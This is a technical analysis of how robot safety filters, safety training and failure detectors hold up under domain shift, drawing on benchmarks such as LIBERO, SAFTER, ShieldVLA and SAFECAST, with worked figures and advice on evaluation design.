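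The gripper-pad results in LIBERO-RIG suggest that changes in contact can affect performance considerably. With pads 25% larger or smaller than normal, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 80.1%, even though the largest pads narrowed the gripper's opening by only 2 mm. The LIBERO-MOR result is therefore not a good reason for the canteen company to drop its trials with wet bowls.

### Changes during the episode

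Averaged over the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, success fell by 32 percentage points under changes made before the episode started and by 26.5 points under changes made during it. The two lists contain different perturbations, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that changes during the episode are easier. The changes made before the start include a lasting fault in the execution of commands, which left 15 of the 17 policies at 5% success or less. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, scored 71.7% and 86.7%, so the task was still possible. Temporary execution faults mid-episode were much milder, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.3% of those episodes.

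Matched pairs of conditions are more informative. In one pair, the robot had to put a target on another object. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when someone moved that other object before the start, and in 29.2% when someone moved it during the task.

To test whether policies use the new images after such a change, the benchmark's developers froze OpenVLA-OFT's images just before the target moved and compared its success rate with that of normal runs. Current images raised success from 0.0% to 5.4% when the target moved, and by about 51 percentage points in undisturbed episodes. OpenVLA-OFT therefore depends heavily on current images for its usual movements, but it can rarely use them to find a target that has moved.

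Supplying images more often didn't solve the problem. Averaged over five disturbances, success was 21.6% when policies carried out all their planned actions before receiving a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth. More frequent images helped a great deal in the experiment with slow control, but there the scene was familiar and the arm had merely gone too far. Here the policies had to produce a new movement.

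Two disturbances together can do much more harm than either alone. π0.5 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes when the instruction was reworded partway through. When the rewording coincided with a failure that the robot had to recover from, its success rate fell to 17.5%, although the paper reports that π0.5 performs well under that failure alone. A result this extreme, like the one for recoloured objects in the same benchmark, needs a separate check that the combined test works properly.

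### Whether robustness training transfers

Training on perturbed scenes can reduce the performance loss, but the benefit is often limited to changes similar to those in the training data. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a version with extra training on LIBERO-Plus's scenes, across all five severity levels of LIBERO-RIG.

| Axis | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | Varied in the extra training? |
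|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera position | 59.0% | 78.7% | Yes |
| Scene camera twist | 70.1% | 86.7% | Yes |
| Scene camera field of view | 87.4% | 92.2% | Yes |
| Wrist camera | 73.0% | 72.3% | No |
| Command frame rotated | 67.3% | 66.3% | No |
| Command strength | 91.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Control rate | 66.1% | 65.3% | No |

On the four remaining axes, the two models also score within 2 points of each other. For scene camera position, the benefit increases with severity, from 1.5 points at level 1 to 28 at level 3 and 30 at level 5. A test with only mild camera movements would have shown almost none of this benefit.

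The extra training didn't help when the wrist camera was twisted, even though twisting it visibly changes the images. The benefit seems to depend on whether the training varied that particular camera.

The same interpretation may explain a surprising result in LIBERO-Pro2.0. When the camera calibration changed, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on LIBERO-Plus scored 0% on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, just like the versions without that training. The version with no wrist camera scored 43.3%. If the change affected the wrist camera, it would make sense that training with varied scene cameras didn't help and that a policy without a wrist camera did better. This is an inference from two tasks, and checking which camera moved would settle it.

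An average gain can also come mostly from one kind of change in the test conditions. When extra training on LIBERO-Pro2.0's own perturbations raised π0.5's average by 22 points, episodes with an obstacle in the arm's path accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. On the other four kinds of change, π0.5 gained only 2 to 13 points. If the canteen has no obstacles in the arm's path, the company should expect a benefit in that range.

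## Testing whether a safety mechanism reduces the loss

The canteen company can add a safety mechanism instead of training its policy further. For example, a filter could alter a command when the arm is about to hit a glass. To learn whether the filter helps when conditions change, the company has to run the robot with and without it, under nominal conditions and at every severity level.

### Running every condition with the mechanism on and off

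Both sets of runs should use the same policy, tasks, starting arrangements and random seeds, so that only the mechanism differs. Let s_off(i) and s_on(i) be the success rates without and with the mechanism at severity level i, with level 0 as the nominal condition. Then

- nominal cost = s_off(0) − s_on(0);
- gain at level i = s_on(i) − s_off(i);
- narrowing at level i = gain at level i − gain at level 0.

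The narrowing is how much the mechanism reduces degradation. It equals the gain at level i minus the gain at level 0. Since the nominal cost is the negative of the gain at level 0, the narrowing also equals the gain at level i plus the nominal cost.

The test has to apply the shift to the safety mechanism as well as the policy. A filter that locates glasses with a camera may miss one in dim light. Many simulated filters read exact object positions from the simulator, so they can't miss a glass this way, and their results show the best case.

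Pairing the runs also helps check the software. If the simulator repeats runs exactly, an episode in which the filter never alters a command should have the same outcome with the filter on and off. If the outcomes differ, something else has changed, possibly the timing. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their filter added 49 milliseconds of computing to each control step, and a robot that takes 20 commands a second has only 50 milliseconds per step. On a slower computer the commands would arrive late, and that delay alone can sharply lower success. The company can isolate this effect with a third set of runs, in which the filter calculates its corrections but the robot ignores them.

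### When degradation shrinks but nothing improves

Suppose the company gets these success rates:

| | Nominal | Dim light | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism off | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Mechanism on | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Gain | −10 points | 0 points | Narrowing: 10 points |

The gap narrows only because the safety mechanism lowers performance under nominal conditions, since the robot does no better in dim light. The retention ratio rises from 56% to 63% for the same reason, so it is just as misleading.

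The company should therefore credit the mechanism with an improvement only if it meets two conditions. With the mechanism on, nominal performance must pass a non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance. The confidence interval for the performance gain under shift must also lie entirely above zero at the severity levels the canteen is likely to reach.

Judging a mechanism by the narrowing can also make a good one look useless. If a mechanism raises success from 80% to 90% in normal light and from 50% to 60% in dim light, the loss stays at 30 points and the narrowing is zero. The narrowing is also harder to measure than the gain in dim light, because it combines the errors of four success rates instead of two. With 200 independent episodes for each rate in the table, the 95% interval is about ±12 points for the narrowing and ±10 for the gain in dim light.

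Without a set margin for acceptable performance loss, the verdict on a safety mechanism depends on the evaluator's preferences. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares a filter that adjusts its own threshold with one that has a fixed threshold. In a simulated driving task, the adjustable filter had up to seven times fewer safety violations, but the car reached up to 30% fewer goals. The paper presents this as a good trade. It probably is for a car among pedestrians, but it might not be acceptable in a warehouse with padded shelves.

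### Separating success, timeouts, safe stops and harm

Neither the harm rate nor the success rate is enough by itself. An arm that never moves does no damage but also completes no tasks, and a robot that puts the bowl on the plate may knock over a glass on the way. For every episode, the company should therefore record whether the robot did any harm and how the episode ended: in success, a timeout, a *safe stop* (the mechanism halted the robot), or another failure such as a dropped bowl.

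*Safe success* means completing the task without any safety violation in the same episode. Evaluators have to count it directly because they can't calculate it from the success and violation rates alone. If a robot succeeds in 70% of episodes and commits a safety violation in 30%, its safe success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

Park and colleagues report all three rates for π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles near the robot's path. They added moving obstacles to the benchmark. The table averages their results over four suites, with 200 episodes per suite at each level.

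| Obstacle | Success, filter off / on | Collisions, off / on | Safe success, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I: still, close to the target | 55% / 68% | 88% / 24% | 12% / 60% |
| Level II: still, in the arm's path | 58% / 71% | 77% / 31% | 20% / 54% |
| Level III: moving | 69% / 69% | 76% / 27% | 21% / 56% |

At level III, the filter has no effect on success but more than doubles safe success, because the unfiltered policy was hitting things while completing most tasks. The contrast is even greater in the LIBERO-Spatial suite at that level, where success fell from 86.5% to 66.5% while safe success rose from 14.5% to 54.5%.

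The filter improved results at every level, but Park and colleagues report no runs without obstacles, so we can't tell whether or how much it lowers performance under nominal conditions. The levels also aren't ordered by severity, since safe success without the filter was lowest at level I.

The *intervention rate* is the share of control steps at which the safety mechanism changes the policy's command. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) studies how this rate trades off against safety and task success. A high rate under nominal conditions, where the robot faces few hazards, suggests that the mechanism is too cautious. The rate doesn't show how large the changes were, so evaluators can also add up their sizes over an episode. In simulated collision avoidance, the method in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*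 (2026) cut the average intervention effort by about half across 100 test cases by taking later interventions into account.

A safety filter that intervenes more often can prevent fewer violations. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the system violated its safety constraint in 46% of runs without a filter, 2% with one learned filter, and 22% with another that switched to its fallback controller too often. The paper used 50 trials, so these rates correspond to 23, 1 and 11 violations, a large enough difference to take seriously.

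### Deciding which contacts are harmful

A robot can't tidy a kitchen without touching things, so counting every contact as a collision exaggerates the danger. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, a simulated benchmark of 80 household tasks for a two-armed robot, count a contact as hazardous in either of two cases:

- an object that isn't part of the task moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees);
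- the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour.

They ran each policy for 1,600 episodes in clean scenes and 1,600 in scenes with 6 to 15 extra objects in the arm's way. From their rates for π0.5, one can work out how the episodes divide:

| Outcome | Clean scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no hazardous contact | 66% | 48% |
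| Success with hazardous contact | 4% | 13% |
| Failure with hazardous contact | 8% | 19% |
| Failure, no hazardous contact | 22% | 20% |

Clutter lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points and the safe success rate by 18, while the rate of harmless failures hardly changed. To raise safe success, a safety mechanism for this robot would need to turn the episodes with hazardous contact, which made up 32% of cluttered episodes, into safe successes. Turning them only into safe stops would reduce damage to the kitchen but leave safe success at 48%.

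Li and colleagues chose their thresholds by experiment, but the result is still a yes or no, so a cup that slides 11 mm counts the same as one that falls on the floor, and a fragile object that cracks without moving 1 cm doesn't count at all. The canteen company could instead record the largest displacement and force in every episode and apply the thresholds afterwards, to see whether its conclusion depends on them. It should also use the same rule in all its comparisons. Park and colleagues count any contact with an obstacle as a collision, so their collision rates aren't comparable with those from RoboPRO.

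### How a filter with a barrier function works

Many safety filters for robot arms use a *control barrier function*. This is a number h, calculated from the state of the robot and its surroundings, that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For an arm near a glass, h could be the distance between the hand and the glass minus a margin of 2 cm. The filter enforces the rule

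dh/dt ≥ −α · h, where α is a positive constant.

The rule lets h shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it can't fall below h₀ · e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the classical form of the method.

Suppose the hand is 10 cm from the glass, so h is 8 cm, and α is 2 per second. The hand may then approach at no more than 16 cm per second. If the policy commands 20 cm per second towards the glass and 5 cm per second sideways, the filter cuts the 20 to 16 and leaves the sideways movement alone. When the hand is 3 cm away, the limit is 2 cm per second. For a command u, and a direction n of length 1 pointing from the glass to the hand, the correction is

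u_safe = u + n · max(0, −(n · u + α · h)).

When the command already satisfies the rule, the maximum is zero and nothing changes.

The guarantee covers only what h describes. Park and colleagues enclose the robot's hand in an ellipsoid and leave out the rest of the arm, so the elbow can still hit something. Their filter also has to exempt the object the robot is meant to touch, or it would keep the hand away from the bowl. They identify that object from the policy's attention weights, which show the part of the image the policy is using. When the weights aren't clearly concentrated on one object, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. If it finds no safe command, it stops the arm.

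Wilkinson and colleagues' filter covers the whole arm and any object it holds. On SafeLIBERO, π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes without the filter and 91.2% with it, so it still collided in about one episode in eleven. Some filters, such as the one in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), deliberately include a slack term that lets the robot violate the constraint, with a penalty. In a trial on a real robot, the arm knocked over a bottle without the *LIBERO-Safety* filter and avoided it with the filter on, but the trial didn't measure how often the filter works.

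### Why a filter can lower the success rate

A safety mechanism's correction can move the arm to a position that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy's next command is more likely to be wrong. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They placed an obstacle on the direct path in every trial and ran each policy 20 times per task, with and without a barrier-function filter.

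| Policy and task | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Safe success, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 0% / 5% |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 45% | 5% | 0% / 5% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 0% / 40% |
| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 70% | 40% | 0% / 40% |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every trial. With it, the arm never did, but π0.5 almost stopped completing the tasks.

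To test their explanation, Huang and colleagues replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations for each task with ones that took more varied paths, such as curves to the left and right. The filter and the amount of data stayed the same. π0.5 then achieved 65% safe success with the sponge and 75% with the drawer. The filter therefore left enough room to do both tasks, which is good evidence that π0.5 had failed earlier because it lacked suitable training.

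They also ran the retrained π0.5 without the filter, but reported only the share of runs free of collisions. With familiar obstacles, this was 80% without the filter and 100% with it. With unfamiliar obstacles, it was 50% and 100%. The filter therefore cut the loss under shift from 30 points to zero, and this is a real benefit because it improved safety with both kinds of obstacle. With 20 runs per rate, though, the drop from 80% to 50% without the filter could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10). Task success without the filter is also missing, so we can't tell whether the filter reduced it.

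Theory can't replace such a test. A theorem in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) limits the cost of a filter:

J(filtered) ≥ J(original) − √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)².

J is the expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. The term ε is the largest difference a single action can make to that total, and δ limits how far the filter changes the probabilities of the policy's actions. The theorem allows a smaller loss when the filter changes these probabilities less. If the robot earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, J lies between 0 and 1, but with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of 140.

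### SAFTER: a robot dog among unfamiliar obstacles

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) gives one of the fuller sets of results for a filter under graded shift. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot has to cross a simulated area 15 metres square to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its laser sensor measures distances of up to 5 metres in 120 directions.

An ordinary barrier function can approve a speed that is safe at the moment but leaves too little room to stop. SAFTER's filter also checks whether the robot could still brake:

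1. Ten times a second, the policy proposes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate.
2. The filter predicts the robot's path if it started braking now. In the filter's model, the speed falls as e^(−8t), so a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another 2/8 = 0.25 metres.
3. It compares 20 points on that path, covering four seconds, with all 120 laser readings. This gives 2,400 safety margins. Further margins cover the current motion, the final state and the speed limits.
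4. It merges all the margins c into a single number, −(1/κ) · ln Σ e^(−κc), which is never larger than the smallest of them. If this number isn't negative, every condition holds.
5. It applies the barrier rule to the merged number and makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. The calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds, against 30.5 when a solver enforces every condition separately.

The filter is also active while the policy learns. Cinun and Hu train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard trial-and-error learning method. The policy learns from the filtered commands the robot carries out, and a small penalty discourages it from proposing commands that the filter has to correct.

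On the training maps, the finished policy reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes with the filter off and 99.7% with it on. It never timed out, so failures fell from 4.9% to 0.3%. The filter therefore raised the success rate even without domain shift. An episode ends in failure if the robot hits an obstacle, touches the boundary wall or falls, so every success is also a safe run. Successful runs took longer with SAFTER, however, averaging 30.7 seconds on the mildest of the new maps, compared with 26.8 seconds for plain SAC, which has no filter. The two averages cover different episodes, since plain SAC succeeded much less often.

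Cinun and Hu then ran 500 test episodes on each of three new maps. Low-Shift has more obstacles than the training maps and swaps the start and goal areas. Medium-Shift narrows the passages. High-Shift narrows them further and adds a square obstacle and obstacles of new sizes. The table includes a version of SAFTER trained without the penalty for corrections.

| Map | SAFTER | SAFTER without the penalty | Plain SAC |
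|---|---|---|---|
| Low-Shift | 98.8% | 95.6% | 34.2% |
| Medium-Shift | 88.6% | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| High-Shift | 61.4% | 76.2% | 17.4% |
| Loss from Low to High | 37.4 points | 19.4 points | 16.8 points |
| Share of success kept | 62% | 80% | 51% |

Plain SAC loses the fewest percentage points between Low-Shift and High-Shift, but only because its Low-Shift success rate is 34.2%, so it has few points to lose. It does worst on every map and keeps the smallest share of its Low-Shift successes.

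Starting the comparison at Low-Shift also leaves out most of plain SAC's loss. Its running average success rate reached 90% on the training maps during training. If that is close to its nominal rate, plain SAC lost about 56 percentage points on the mildest new map and 73 on the hardest. SAFTER lost 1 point on the mildest and 38 on the hardest.

### Giving up a little at low shift

Removing the penalty lowered SAFTER's success by 3.2 points at Low-Shift and raised it by 14.8 points at High-Shift. If the episodes are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 1 to 5 points for the drop and 9 to 21 for the gain. The gain is clear, but whether the drop is acceptable depends on the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the result would narrowly fail.

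Counting timeouts and failures separately makes the choice easier. Without the penalty, timeouts at Low-Shift rose from 0% to 4.2%, but failures such as collisions fell from 1.2% to 0.2%. At High-Shift, failures fell from 38.6% to 20.6%. A company that cares mainly about damage would prefer the version without the penalty on all three maps.

This comparison tests a training penalty, with the filter on in both versions. It uses Low-Shift as the nominal condition because Cinun and Hu don't report this version's results on the training maps.

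### What the filter itself contributes under shift

Cinun and Hu switched the filter off only on the training maps. All their results for SAFTER on new maps have it on, so they don't give the filter's gain at any level of shift. The High-Shift results, for example, fill only two of the four cells that an evaluator would need:

| Training | Filter off in the test | Filter on in the test |
|---|---|---|
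| Without the filter (plain SAC) | 17.4% | Not reported |
| With the filter (SAFTER) | Not reported | 61.4% |

The 44-point difference combines the effect of learning with the filter and the effect of having it on during the test, and either effect could account for most of the difference.

Another experiment suggests that training matters a lot. Training uses the derivative of the filter's correction to calculate how a change in the policy's command would change the command the robot carries out. Cinun and Hu replaced this derivative with a cruder one and left the filter unchanged. With the filter on, success at High-Shift fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, and the other 93.8% of episodes ended in a collision or a fall.

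A filter with a proof of safety can fail this often because the proof covers a simplified robot under continuous control. The real filter updates ten times a second and checks the braking path only at selected moments. It also assumes that the legs carry out each speed command accurately. Cinun and Hu state these limits. A badly trained policy may keep taking the robot into places where they matter.

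Trials on a real Go2 don't separate the two effects either. SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one layout and 23 of 30 on another, while the best of the other methods succeeded in 19 and 5. The lead on the second layout is convincing, but the three extra successes on the first could easily be chance.

The two missing tests would each take only 1,500 simulated episodes. Running SAFTER's trained policy on the three new maps with the filter off would show the filter's gain at every level of shift. Adding the filter to plain SAC on the same maps would show how much it helps a policy that has never trained with it.

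## What tests of safety mechanisms under shift have found

The tests of SAFTER leave gaps, and so do four other studies, chosen as examples of three kinds of safety mechanism. Safety training changes the policy itself, a failure detector monitors it, and a safety filter corrects its commands. For each study, the canteen company can ask whether the mechanism preserved nominal performance, whether it reduced the loss under shift, and whether the shift also affected the mechanism's own perception of the scene.

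### Safety training under new colours and lighting

SafeVLA, an earlier method, trains a VLA model by trial and error and subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from its reward. It adjusts the weight of the penalty until the average safety cost per episode fits a budget. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that this can make a policy too cautious where there is no danger and still allow serious violations, since only the average has to fit. Their own method treats safe and dangerous situations separately:

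1. A vision-language model scores each camera frame for hazards, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A calibration step turns the scores into a safety margin ℓ, which is positive in safe frames and negative in unsafe ones.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates the worst margin still to come. Its training target is (1 − γ) · ℓ + γ · min(ℓ, Q′), where Q′ is the estimate for the next step. If the current margin is 1, the next estimate is −1 and γ is 0.99, the target is −0.98. A safe moment just before a collision therefore counts as dangerous.
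3. Where the estimate is above a small threshold, the policy learns only from the task reward. Elsewhere it learns only to raise the estimate.

After training, the robot runs the policy alone, without the critic.

Tayal and Nambi tested this under shift in three simulated environments. In TurtleBot-Nav, a small wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball past an obstacle. In Safety-CHORES Nav, a mobile robot moves through a house, and in Safety-CHORES Fetch, it also fetches an object. They froze the trained weights, then changed the main colours of the scene, the lighting, or both to settings absent from training. They ran 200 episodes of each variant and counted only safe successes as successes. The shifted figures below are averages over the three conditions.

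| Environment | Method | Success, nominal / shifted | Safety cost, nominal / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | ShieldVLA | 54% / 54% | 6.9 / 8.1 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | SafeVLA | 34% / 30% | 14.6 / 22.7 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | ShieldVLA | 68% / 68% | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | SafeVLA | 59% / 56% | 1.8 / 3.0 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | ShieldVLA | 49% / 45% | 5.5 / 6.6 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | SafeVLA | 34% / 31% | 9.0 / 12.0 |

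ShieldVLA lost between 0 and 4 points of success on average, and SafeVLA lost 3 or 4. Losses this small could be due to chance. With 200 nominal episodes, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so ShieldVLA's 4-point loss on Fetch could be anything from a slight gain to an 11-point loss. Retraining ShieldVLA from other random seeds also changed its nominal success rate by 3 to 5 points.

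The safety costs differ much more. On TurtleBot-Nav, the cost rose by 8.1 for SafeVLA and by 1.2 for ShieldVLA. Tayal and Nambi don't report how much the cost varied between episodes, but SafeVLA's three shifted results agree closely (22.6, 22.7 and 22.7), so a fluke is unlikely.

The result for both changes together is unclear because the main text describes the condition as new colours and new lighting at once, while the appendix describes it as the average of the five single changes. For ShieldVLA on TurtleBot-Nav, that average would be a success rate of 54% and a cost of 7.0, but the appendix reports 54% and 10.7.

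### Why success can hold steady while the safety cost rises

A single violation makes an episode unsuccessful. Any further violations add to the safety cost but can't lower the success rate again. On TurtleBot-Nav, the cost is the number of control steps, a tenth of a second each, that the robot spends inside the obstacle's radius. (The simulated obstacle doesn't physically stop it.) Successful episodes cost nothing, so the unsuccessful ones account for the whole total:

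- under nominal conditions, SafeVLA's cost is 14.6 / 0.66, or about 22 steps per unsuccessful episode;
- with new colours, it is 22.6 / 0.71, or about 32 steps.

The robot failed only slightly more often, but when it failed, it stayed inside the obstacle about a second longer. Similarly, a canteen robot could go from knocking over one glass per failed attempt to knocking over three without any change in its success rate.

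A policy can have a low safety cost and still perform poorly. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded hazard scores with a plain collision signal, ShieldVLA's safety cost on TurtleBot-Nav fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but its success rate also fell, from 54% to 31%.

In nominal performance, safety training clearly raised the rate of safe success. ShieldVLA succeeded safely in 54% of trials on TurtleBot-Nav, 68% on Nav and 49% on Fetch, compared with 30%, 45% and 15% for the same kind of policy without safety training. But Tayal and Nambi don't report how often the robots reached the goal regardless of safety, so safety training may have lowered that rate.

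The policy without safety training was not tested under the new colours and lights, so it is unclear whether safety training reduced the loss under shift. The missing test matters most for SafeVLA, because its shifted results on TurtleBot-Nav (30% success, cost 22.7) are almost identical to the nominal results of the policy without safety training (30% and 22.2). SafeVLA may have lost its whole advantage under shift, or the other policy may have declined just as much.

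In this test, the safety mechanism was exposed to the shift because the safe behaviour is part of the policy and depends on the same cameras. Tayal and Nambi attribute ShieldVLA's steadier results to the critic, which they say becomes more cautious when images are unfamiliar and steers the policy away from danger. But they also say that the robot runs without the critic, which doesn't fit this explanation. Perhaps the policy learned to stay farther from obstacles, which they could check by measuring the distances.

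### How a failure detector gets its threshold

A failure detector leaves the policy as it is and raises an alarm when an episode seems to be going wrong. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, build on a detector called SAFE. At every step, a small network turns the policy's internal activations into a risk score. The detector then needs a threshold for the alarm, and SAFE sets it with a method called functional conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

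1. Run the policy under nominal conditions and keep the successful episodes.
2. Average their risk scores at each time step *t* to get a typical curve, μ(t).
3. For each successful episode, find the largest amount by which its score rises above that curve.
4. Choose an acceptable share of false alarms, α. With *n* episodes, sort the *n* amounts and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
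5. Raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds μ(t) + q.

Rajaprakash and colleagues had 45 successful nominal episodes for this step with the model π0 in simulation. With α at 0.1, *q* is the 42nd smallest amount, so three of the 45 episodes would have set off the alarm. If later episodes come from the same conditions, at most 10% of the successful ones should cause a false alarm, though strictly this requires computing the average curve from separate episodes. The method doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

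A change in lighting or texture violates the condition that guarantee depends on. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and scores peak at about 0.40 in successful episodes and about 0.75 in failing ones. A red tabletop changes the images, which changes the activations and the scores. If all scores rise by 0.25, successful episodes peak at about 0.65 and set off the alarm. If they fall by 0.25, failing episodes peak at about 0.50 and the detector misses them. Failing episodes still score higher than successful ones in both cases, so a measure based only on the ranking of the scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

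### What SAFECAST measured

SAFECAST adds episodes from altered conditions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. In the main version, the alterations are extra objects on the table and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested it on 2,406 episodes in perturbed scenes from LIBERO-Plus, and on a real arm under shifts that included new objects, clutter and changed lighting.

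Their results contain both kinds of error. In simulation, π0 failed in 860 of the 2,406 episodes, and the detectors caught practically all of these failures. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of failures caught). When recall is 1, precision equals F1 / (2 − F1), so one can work out the false alarms at α = 0.1:

- For SAFE, F1 is 0.807 and precision is 0.68. That makes about 1,270 alarms, of which 410 were false. They hit 27% of the successful episodes, although the threshold was meant to allow 10%.
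- For SAFECAST, F1 is 0.895 and precision is 0.81. The false alarms hit 13% of the successful episodes.

Adding altered episodes therefore halved the false alarms without missing more failures. This is the best evidence in the study that the method helps.

On the real arm, the detectors missed failures instead. At the same α, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.17 with π0, which means it caught only about a tenth of the failures. SAFECAST scored 0.30 and caught about a fifth. Averaged over nine values of α, SAFECAST scored 0.54, while an alarm that went off in every episode would have scored 0.73. With another model, π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, against 0.77 for the constant alarm. The shift may not be the main cause of the poor result with π0, because SAFE had only 14 successful real episodes for setting the threshold. At α = 0.1, the episode with the highest detector score set the threshold by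 itself.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained the detector and set its threshold on LIBERO-Spatial episodes with changed lighting or tabletop texture, then tested it on LIBERO-Plus as before. The light was warm and dim, cool and bright, or nearly dark, and the tabletop was red, blue or marble. Combining the three lighting changes worked at least as well as using any one of them, and so did combining the three textures. But these detectors mostly did worse than the version with extra objects and reworded instructions, so more variety in the calibration data doesn't automatically give a better detector.

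The experiment doesn't show how false alarms change when only the lamp or the tabletop changes. LIBERO-Plus varies both, so splitting the existing test results by type of change would answer that without new episodes. The experiment also didn't test the detectors under nominal conditions, so it doesn't show how much performance they lose under shift. The shift did affect the detectors' input, because they work from the policy's activations.

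The study measured only detection, so alarms did not change what the robot did. If the robot stopped at every alarm and nobody restarted it, false alarms would lower π0's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 64% to 47% with SAFE and to 56% with SAFECAST. The failures could become safe stops, but only if the alarm came before any damage. The F1 score does not measure this, because it counts an alarm the same whether it comes in the first or last second of an episode.

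### When the filter itself causes the shift

A safety filter can cause a domain shift even when the room has not changed, because its corrections can move the arm to positions the demonstrations did not cover. The filter may then have to correct the policy's next command too, which moves the arm even further from the demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues describe this with three distributions of states. Let p₀ be the states in ordinary demonstrations, p_F the states that the robot reaches with the filter on, and p_v the states in a set of more varied demonstrations. If the varied ones make up a share β of the training data, then

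D(mixture, p_F) ≤ (1 − β) · D(p₀, p_F) + β · D(p_v, p_F),

where D is the total variation distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less. Training data move closer to filtered operation whenever the varied demonstrations are closer to it than the ordinary ones. The inequality is sound, but it assumes what an engineer would most like to know. Nobody can calculate p_F in advance, because it depends on the policy, the filter and the obstacles. Huang and colleagues don't measure the distances afterwards either, so the case for their method, InteR-VLA, depends on the trials.

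Some demonstrations took varied paths across a clear table. In others, the operator steered over, left or right of a real obstacle. Each result comes from 20 trials with the filter on.

| Model and task | Safe success, ordinary demonstrations | Varied paths | Detours round obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 40% | 75% | 75% |
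| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter alone raised the result from 0% to only 5% or 40%, so the improvement to as much as 90% also depended on a second change. The 0% without a filter is partly due to the design of the test, because the ordinary demonstrations always took the direct path, which the obstacle blocked.

The benefit carried over to unfamiliar obstacles. Huang and colleagues tested obstacles that were twice as wide, 1.3 times as tall, of other types, or in new places. In every case, policies trained on either kind of varied data scored at least 20 points higher than those trained on ordinary demonstrations. GR00T N1.5 reached 90% safe success with some unfamiliar sizes. On the sponge task with unfamiliar locations, it scored 70% after training on varied paths, compared with 75% for familiar obstacles. That difference is one trial in 20, so the results can't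 measure the loss of performance precisely.

The varied data also helped in two harder tests. With two obstacles at once, or with a gooseneck-shaped obstacle, π0.5 completed at least 55% of trials safely, compared with 0% and 5% when trained on ordinary demonstrations. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When half of the training data were detours from the sponge task and half were ordinary drawer demonstrations, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% with only ordinary data. This suggests that the policy had learned something general about recovering from a correction, rather than just memorising a few detours.

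The tests covered the filter's perception only partly. The filter finds the obstacle in a colour image with an object detector and measures its shape with a depth camera. The tests included new types of obstacle to challenge the detector, and the filter still prevented every collision. But the lighting stayed the same, and depth cameras often misread transparent objects, so the filter needs a separate test for use in a canteen full of drinking glasses.

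The study's larger gap is that it didn't test nominal performance. An obstacle always blocked the path, so the results don't show whether the filter, or training mostly on detours, makes the robot worse at moving a sponge across an empty table.

### Braking without leaving the planned path

A filter can avoid the problem of unfamiliar positions by changing only the arm's speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, do this with *path-consistent braking*:

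1. The policy outputs a sequence of actions, and the software turns them into a smooth path through the same points.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter plans a short movement along that path followed by a full stop on the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during the movement and the stop, and all the space that a person nearby could reach in that time.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the movement. If they do, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

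For tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the filter limits the impact energy to 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move and 0.001 joules near an eye. The policies receive images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow arm doesn't in itself give them an unfamiliar input.

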